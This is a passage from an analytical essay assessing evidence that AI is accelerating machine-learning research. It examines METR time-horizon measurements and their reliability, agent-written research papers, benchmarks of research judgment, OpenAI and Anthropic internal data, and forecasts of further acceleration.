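The same curve gives an 80 percent time horizon of only 1.9 hours, a more relevant figure for someone who needs dependable work. The results in this example lie exactly on the curve, but real results are scattered around it, and software has to find the closest fit. A few tasks can then change the estimated horizon a lot. If the model had solved three of the 16-hour tasks instead of two, its 50 percent horizon would have been about 6.7 hours.

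Published time horizons have wide margins of error. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026 the strongest models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so METR built a harder set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rougher figure of about a working week, without a success rate. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about one hour on the older tasks.

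Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on the coding tasks and on the optimization tasks, which involve improving something measurable, such as a program's running time. This is good evidence that general models have reached expert level in the engineering part of machine-learning research. The human standard is also rising, because engineers work with AI too. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people using the older Opus 4.6.

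METR also included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. A good evaluation has to measure the intended skill, leave no way to earn points without it, and be neither trivial nor impossible for current models. According to Faisal, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task. A year earlier, it had rated every model "clearly below the bar".

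METR still judged none of the designs good enough to use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts this more strongly, reporting that METR employees considered none of them useful. METR's rating is more informative than either summary because it shows that the best model is now close to that standard and that models have improved a lot in a year.

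Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A researcher interpreting an experiment must also judge whether a conclusion follows from the reasons given, but philosophy differs enough from machine learning that this result is only indirect evidence about research skill.

One would expect reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to produce this contrast between coding and judgment. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. But METR has too few judgment tasks to establish a reliable trend, so it is too early to conclude that judgment is improving more slowly than coding, although models are clearly worse at it.

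### How reliable time horizons are

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the older set of 228 tasks, using results from 26 models. They replaced the formula's straight line with a curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also better predicted results that the researchers had left out of the fit.

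The correction matters most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Above 30 minutes, the relation is close to the straight line METR assumed, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason it must stay straight for tasks longer than those in the data. If tasks of 30 and 60 hours were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could double a model's horizon, whereas if they differed greatly in difficulty, even a large improvement might barely lengthen it.

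They also found that repeated attempts at the same task usually end the same way. In 83 percent of model-task pairs, either every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. If attempts were independent, the standard formula would give about 60 percent. A model with a four-hour horizon can therefore do some four-hour tasks almost every time and others almost never, a form of jaggedness that can't be seen from the horizon alone.

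Errors in the human times are a separate problem. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating those times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

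The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves because a constant error does not affect it. If METR had recorded every human time as half its true value, every horizon would also be half its true value, but the doubling time would be unchanged. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the trend. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its fastest engineers. The recorded times for long tasks would then be shorter than a typical engineer would need, and progress measured against typical engineers would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

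Measurement is weakest for long tasks, which the latest models have now reached. In the older set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates too. A model's time horizon also depends on whose times are used. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that METR's testers were professional contractors with about five years of experience on average. A world expert might need far less time, so a model's horizon would be shorter if measured in expert hours.

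The mix of tasks can also distort the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task of two to four hours in the original set, but the set had only six such tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could have raised a model's horizon by training it on such contests, without making it much better at research.

The exact form of the curve seems to matter less. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used a set of mathematical programming problems to compare METR's formula with an exponentially falling curve, which would result if a model had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. The paper cautions that METR's curve is only a convenient description and does not explain why models fail.

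These checks support the finding of rapid progress on software tasks much better than they support any particular number of hours. They also don't show that the number applies to other kinds of work. The time a task takes people predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak relation on tasks that involve understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues also found a weak relation across a broad range of jobs, so a day spent choosing research questions may be much harder for a model than a day of programming.

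### Agents with a whole research project

Some developers have tested AI on entire research projects by submitting the papers it wrote to scientific conferences. An acceptance is weak evidence of skill, because a developer can submit many papers and publicize only the successes. Reviewers also disagree about which papers to accept. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

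Kirgis and colleagues designed a stricter test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so it could not look up the findings. The questions were about the personas that language models adopt and about detecting when the data in a table have changed enough to make a model unreliable. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work.

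The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired computing environments that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and neither paper made substantial progress on its question.

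The agents' early hypotheses closely resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents tested theirs poorly. They used small or artificial data sets, treated a failed test as proof that an idea was wrong, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

Dropping an idea after one failed test can lead a researcher to reject good ideas. Suppose three ideas are all correct, but a small experiment has only a 30 percent chance of showing that any one of them works. A researcher who tests each idea once has a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of dropping all three. An experienced researcher would question the experiments before giving up on the ideas.

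Feedback from AI reviewers did not fix the projects. The reviewers criticized many of the flaws that the human experts later did, but they listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they needed to change the research. The agents also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A similar test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced nearly all the same failures.

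The study covers two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases could explain a borderline rejection but are unlikely to explain scores this low. The result may not hold for the newest models, because stronger ones have come out since Kirgis and colleagues published it in August. The agents also had six days, while the original researchers worked for months.

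An agent that chooses its own question has an even harder task. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that repeatedly went from a broad research area to a finished paper without research advice from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as favorable or borderline for a workshop, which has a lower standard than a main conference, but gave them low ratings for novelty and generality. The study concludes that such agents most need to improve at finding questions that matter.

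### Attempts to measure research judgment

A whole project takes days to run and grade, and it can fail for many reasons. Some researchers have therefore tried to test judgment separately by asking models to predict which research will turn out well.

TastyBench tested whether models from late 2025 could predict which research ideas would be cited faster. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, and kept the 38 that introduced new training methods for mathematics, coding or reasoning. It ranked these papers by how quickly other researchers cited them over the first 15 months. A language model summarized the idea behind each paper without revealing the results. The models under test compared these ideas two at a time and predicted which would be cited faster. TastyBench combined the predictions into a ranking, using a method like the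 one that produces chess ratings, and measured its correlation with the citation ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly, no matter how the researchers worded the request. Longer summaries, available for 25 of the papers, did not help much. Gemini did better, with a correlation of 0.525, when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, but these sections often hint at how well the method worked.

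With so few papers, TastyBench can detect only fairly strong judgment. Two unrelated rankings of 38 papers have a correlation beyond ±0.32 about 5 percent of the time, and for 25 papers the threshold is ±0.40. The test could therefore easily fail to distinguish a model with modest skill from one that is guessing. Citations are also a poor measure of quality, since they depend on an author's fame and on how fashionable a topic is. The test includes only papers with at least 20 citations, so it doesn't measure whether a model can recognize hopeless ideas.

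A more basic objection is that nobody gave the same test to human researchers. If experienced researchers also scored close to zero, the result would show that citations are hard to predict, not that models have worse judgment than people. TastyBench acknowledges this and concludes only that the models did not have superhuman research taste.

Anthropic's *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models with human researchers at judging proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time.

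Fable 5 answered 60 percent of the 92 pairs correctly, or about 55. Guessing would get 46 right on average, and 55 or more about 4 percent of the time, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than expected from chance. A typical researcher would get about 71. The evidence that Fable 5 does worse than people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does better than guessing.

The test measures agreement with experts, however, and experts can be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes experiments in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas. After experts carried out both sets of ideas, the advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished projects based on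 human ideas. Reviewers evidently overrated the model's ideas when they saw only the proposals.

### How researchers acquire judgment

On one common account, research judgment is an intuition that people build by seeing the results of many experiments. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a version of this account in 2025, comparing the researcher's intuition to a neural network that learns from feedback. A researcher makes a choice, sees the outcome and gets slightly better at choosing. Advice from a mentor speeds this up, because the learner also benefits from outcomes the mentor has seen.

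The account implies that people should learn some kinds of judgment much faster than others. A researcher who runs two small experiments every working day sees about 10,000 results in 20 years. If the same researcher completes three projects a year, they get only 60 results from which to learn what makes a good project. Many of these results are also ambiguous, since a project can fail because of a bad idea, bad luck or a programming error.

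If this account is right, AI can be trained to have better judgment, and its judgment will improve first where outcomes come quickly, such as in choosing the next small experiment. A thousand agents that each ran ten experiments a day would produce as many results in a day as the researcher saw in 20 years. A developer could train one model on all of those results, including the unpublished failures. The agents in the shadow evaluation abandoned ideas too soon, as inexperienced researchers do. Researchers learn to persist by watching many good ideas fail a first test.

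Models' ability to choose research directions should improve more slowly. It may take two years to find out whether a direction was fruitful, and running more agents does not shorten that wait, although models could learn from records of past projects. The prediction also depends on how much a model learns from each outcome. If a model needs a thousand times as many examples as a person, it would need 60,000 projects to learn what a person learns from 60, and few laboratories have records of that many.

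In a 2025 experiment, Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing research ideas from published papers and tested whether AI models could tell which idea had performed better on standard benchmarks. General models such as o3 did no better than guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search earlier papers. The resulting system chose correctly for 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs. On a set of questions about language processing, it scored 64 percent, while human experts scored 49 percent, about the same as guessing.

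In this case, the skill came from specialist training rather than broad ability. The low human score also strengthens the objection to TastyBench, since experts may be much worse at such predictions than people assume. The experiment covers only a narrow part of judgment, because somebody had already chosen the question and a benchmark could settle the answer. To teach a model which questions deserve two years of work, the same training would need enough past choices whose value researchers can agree on.

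## What AI laboratories record about AI doing their research

AI laboratories probably have the most complete records of research choices, including the ones that went wrong, because their staff now do much of their work in sessions with AI agents. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures from such sessions, and Anthropic also let METR examine unpublished internal data. The figures come from real research rather than test tasks, but nobody set up the work as an experiment, and the companies decide what outsiders may read.

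### OpenAI's "research intern"

On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an "automated AI researcher". Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision.

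An "intern" in this sense could be expert at running experiments without knowing which ones matter. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output rose in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. OpenAI measured output in tokens, though, which weakens this as evidence that the agents lack skill at planning. A decision to drop a project takes a sentence, far less than the thousands of lines in a training program, so planning would be a small share of a human researcher's output too.

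By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a program that never works adds a full workday. Kahn, however, reports the figure as three days of research output, and Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that it may sound like three additional researchers.

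### How often agents finish a task

OpenAI's researchers give agents tasks in their ordinary work, and another AI agent judges whether each task succeeded. For the September report, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

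Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can greatly distort the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks had a clear outcome and agents succeeded at 20 of them, the reported rate would be 50 percent, but the true rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. The remaining tasks are also more likely to be of a kind that is easy to judge, such as writing code that either runs or crashes.

OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on November 18, with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human intervention:

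| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase may not reflect the agents' improvement alone. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 80 to 90 percent on easy tasks and from 30 to 50 percent on hard ones. If researchers respond by raising the share of hard tasks from 20 to 70 percent, the overall rate falls from 70 to 62 percent, even though the agent has improved on both kinds of task. The overall rate can also overstate improvement if researchers learn which tasks agents do badly and stop delegating them.

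Success rates also differ widely between kinds of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the inference and serving tasks as complex coding tasks and quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

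The low rate for inference code is surprising, since a computer can check whether such code gives the right outputs and how fast it runs. The inference tasks may simply be harder or longer than the monitoring ones. Monitoring may also be easier to get right by default, because an agent that reports no problem is usually correct if most training runs go well. Still, the low rate for inference code shows that a task can be too difficult for current agents even when a computer can check the results.

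Researchers evidently find the agents useful. Asked hypothetically, OpenAI's median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep them. But such answers are weak evidence of the agents' skill. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticized a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

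### Ramez Naam's argument about real tasks

Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours in November, while more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI still failed or needed human help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in messier real work because they favor clear-cut tasks that a program can score.

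Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and compared them with horizons from real use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. He found the gap was growing. For the strongest models of September 1, his conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

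The size of the gap depends heavily on the required success rate. METR's formula, applied to OpenAI's four published rates, gives a rough idea of how much. The calculation treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which are one doubling apart. In October, the logarithm of the odds of success was −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, so each doubling lowers it by 0.46. At 50 percent success it is zero, which corresponds to tasks about a third of a doubling shorter than 2.8 hours, or 2.2 hours. At 80 percent it is 1.39, which corresponds to tasks 3.4 doublings shorter, or 16 minutes. The same steps for March give the other row:

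| | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The shortest tasks in these groups take two hours, so the 80 percent figures are far outside the range of the data, but the October figure is close to Naam's. At 50 percent, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's horizon, a much smaller gap than 133 times. The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than the 3.6 months METR reports, but not drastically. Naam has a good case that agents are not yet dependable on real tasks, even short ones, but his claim that they are improving very slowly holds only at the 80 percent threshold.

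Naam's essay also responds to three criticisms, one of which is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that nobody collected, or for a fix that the hardware does not allow. If a fifth of requests were impossible, the success rate could never exceed 80 percent, so even a perfect agent would barely have an 80 percent horizon. Counting only the possible tasks would then raise October's rates from 46 and 35 percent to 57.5 and 44 percent, and the 50 percent horizon from 2.2 to 4.1 hours.

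METR's own horizons could also be too long. A systematic timing error of the size that ErnestScribbler considered would change them by a factor of 2.3. If such an error had lengthened the horizons, and a fifth of the tasks were impossible, correcting for both would reduce the gap from twelvefold to about threefold. Nobody has established that the timings are off by this much or that so many tasks are impossible.

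The other two criticisms are that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the conversion and that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the ones Naam studied. Real requests also often depend on things the researcher knows but has not written down, such as why an earlier version failed, so even a skilled person from outside the company would fail some of these tasks on the first attempt. To find out whether agents lag behind human specialists on these tasks, OpenAI would have to give the same written requests to people who had no part in the project.

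### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

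METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

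Scores for newer, unreleased models strengthen the case for a real change of pace, because they do not fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could fit that pattern, with the jump coming when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR is more confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and it thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2.

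Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

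An earlier public statement shows how much redaction can matter. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the document was just below 2, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a speedup of 1.3 times.

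### How much of the speed-up requires judgment

The pace of research could double even if AI is good at only some parts of it. If the pace would be 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI and is 2 times that pace with it, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. That could happen if AI did 40 percent of the researchers' work and the rest took as long as before, since 1/0.6 is about 1.7. Coding and running experiments could easily make up that share of the work. If computing power also limits progress, AI would have to save the researchers more time, but it could still do so without making their decisions.

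The same reasoning limits what code output can show. It comes up in a discussion of an analysis of Anthropic's rising code output by Kwa, a METR researcher. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time, and every result needs a fixed amount of coding and of other work. Even if coding became instant, researchers could at most double their results, which would need only twice as much code. Any code beyond that is either worth less or replaces some of the other work, for example when a team tests many versions of an idea instead of thinking about which to build. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

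Epoch AI, an outside group, studied the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. AI judges estimated how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, a contributor's estimated total for the day exceeded 24 hours on 8 percent of contributor-days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

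Experiments can measure time savings more directly, though they have become difficult to run. In the first half of 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. It began a larger experiment that August, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that their absence probably made AI look less helpful than it was. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on any one task.

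The pilot METR published on November 30 avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

The result compares two models, so it does not show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than with no AI. The script's running time is also easy to check, and METR chose the problem and defined success, which are the parts of research where judgment matters most. Random assignment prevented better engineers from choosing the better model, although in a small group more of them could still have been assigned to it by chance.

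### Anthropic's comparison of research steps

Anthropic tried to measure judgment itself, using records of its researchers' open-ended work with Claude. It described the results in an article named "When AI builds itself". *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post about the article, explains the method:

1. Anthropic picked out moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn.
2. A model received only what had happened before that moment and proposed the next step.
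3. A second Claude model, which could see how the work eventually turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

The judge preferred the model's step in 50 percent of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and in 60 percent for Claude Mythos. The comparison includes only moments when the human went wrong, so the 50 percent figure does not support the blog post's conclusion that human researchers' taste is no longer better than AI's.

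If a researcher takes a good step at 80 of 100 moments, the comparison includes only the other 20. A model that takes a good step half the time would win about 10 of those 20 and score 50 percent, although it would take only 50 good steps over all 100 moments. A second researcher who was as good as the first, but made mistakes at different moments, would win about 16 of the 20 and score 80 percent. In practice, the moments when a researcher goes wrong are probably harder than average, so the second researcher would score below 80 percent, and the model may do better at the 80 moments left out. Anthropic could find out what score would match human performance by asking other researchers to propose a step at the same moments.

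The judging has a similar bias. The researcher's step is known to have led to a bad outcome, but nobody carried out the model's step, so any flaws in it stay hidden. A Claude judge may also prefer another Claude model's writing. The improvement from Opus 4.7 to Mythos is better evidence than either score, because the same biases affect both models. It suggests that models are getting better at judging the next step, as one would expect, because this kind of judgment gets the fastest feedback. The comparison covers only work that was already under way, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose a question worth two years of effort.

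### Will machine-learning research come early or late?

If general models master the easily checked fields first, machine-learning research might come among the last, because its most valuable decisions take months or years to evaluate. But there are also good reasons to expect models to master it early. AI laboratories want this skill for themselves because, unlike skill in animation, it helps them build their next model. They own records of their failed experiments, a kind of record that other fields rarely publish, and they employ many of the specialists who can tell a good result from a bad one.

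So far, both expectations are right about different parts of the field. Public models match or beat skilled people on most of METR's coding and optimization tasks, while the best of them still fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. AI has therefore become skilled at machine-learning engineering earlier than at many less technical kinds of work. It has not developed research judgment as early, judging by the rejected papers and weak evaluation designs that agents produce when they work alone. A laboratory can make up for some of this by having agents try more ideas, but OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and computing power may limit how many ideas agents can try.

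The boldest forecasts assume that the acceleration compounds. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If each year's worth of progress doubles the pace again, the next takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and the total never exceeds twelve months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, presents superintelligence within a year as the naive extrapolation from METR's findings. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She also reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. METR's separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that models from July had crossed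 an early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly METR ruled them out.

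Recent forecasts have been both too low and too high. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate. Mowshowitz puts current progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid automation. Naam finds that the task lengths in the same scenario are more than 100 times those in OpenAI's and Google's records. Both findings can be true, because Mowshowitz is comparing the pace of research and Naam is comparing what agents can finish without help.

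The choice of data alone can move a forecast by years. If METR's 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027. The 50 percent horizon estimated from OpenAI's delegated tasks would reach that length around May 2029. At 80 percent success, the date would be after 2040, though it depends on two very uncertain estimates. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher falls between the first two dates.

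Todd's forecast is the most demanding of these, because leading research includes choosing which projects to pursue. A laboratory could test the forecast before mid-2027 by letting a model allocate part of the laboratory's computing power among competing projects and letting researchers allocate an equal part, but it would have to wait for the projects to finish before comparing the results.
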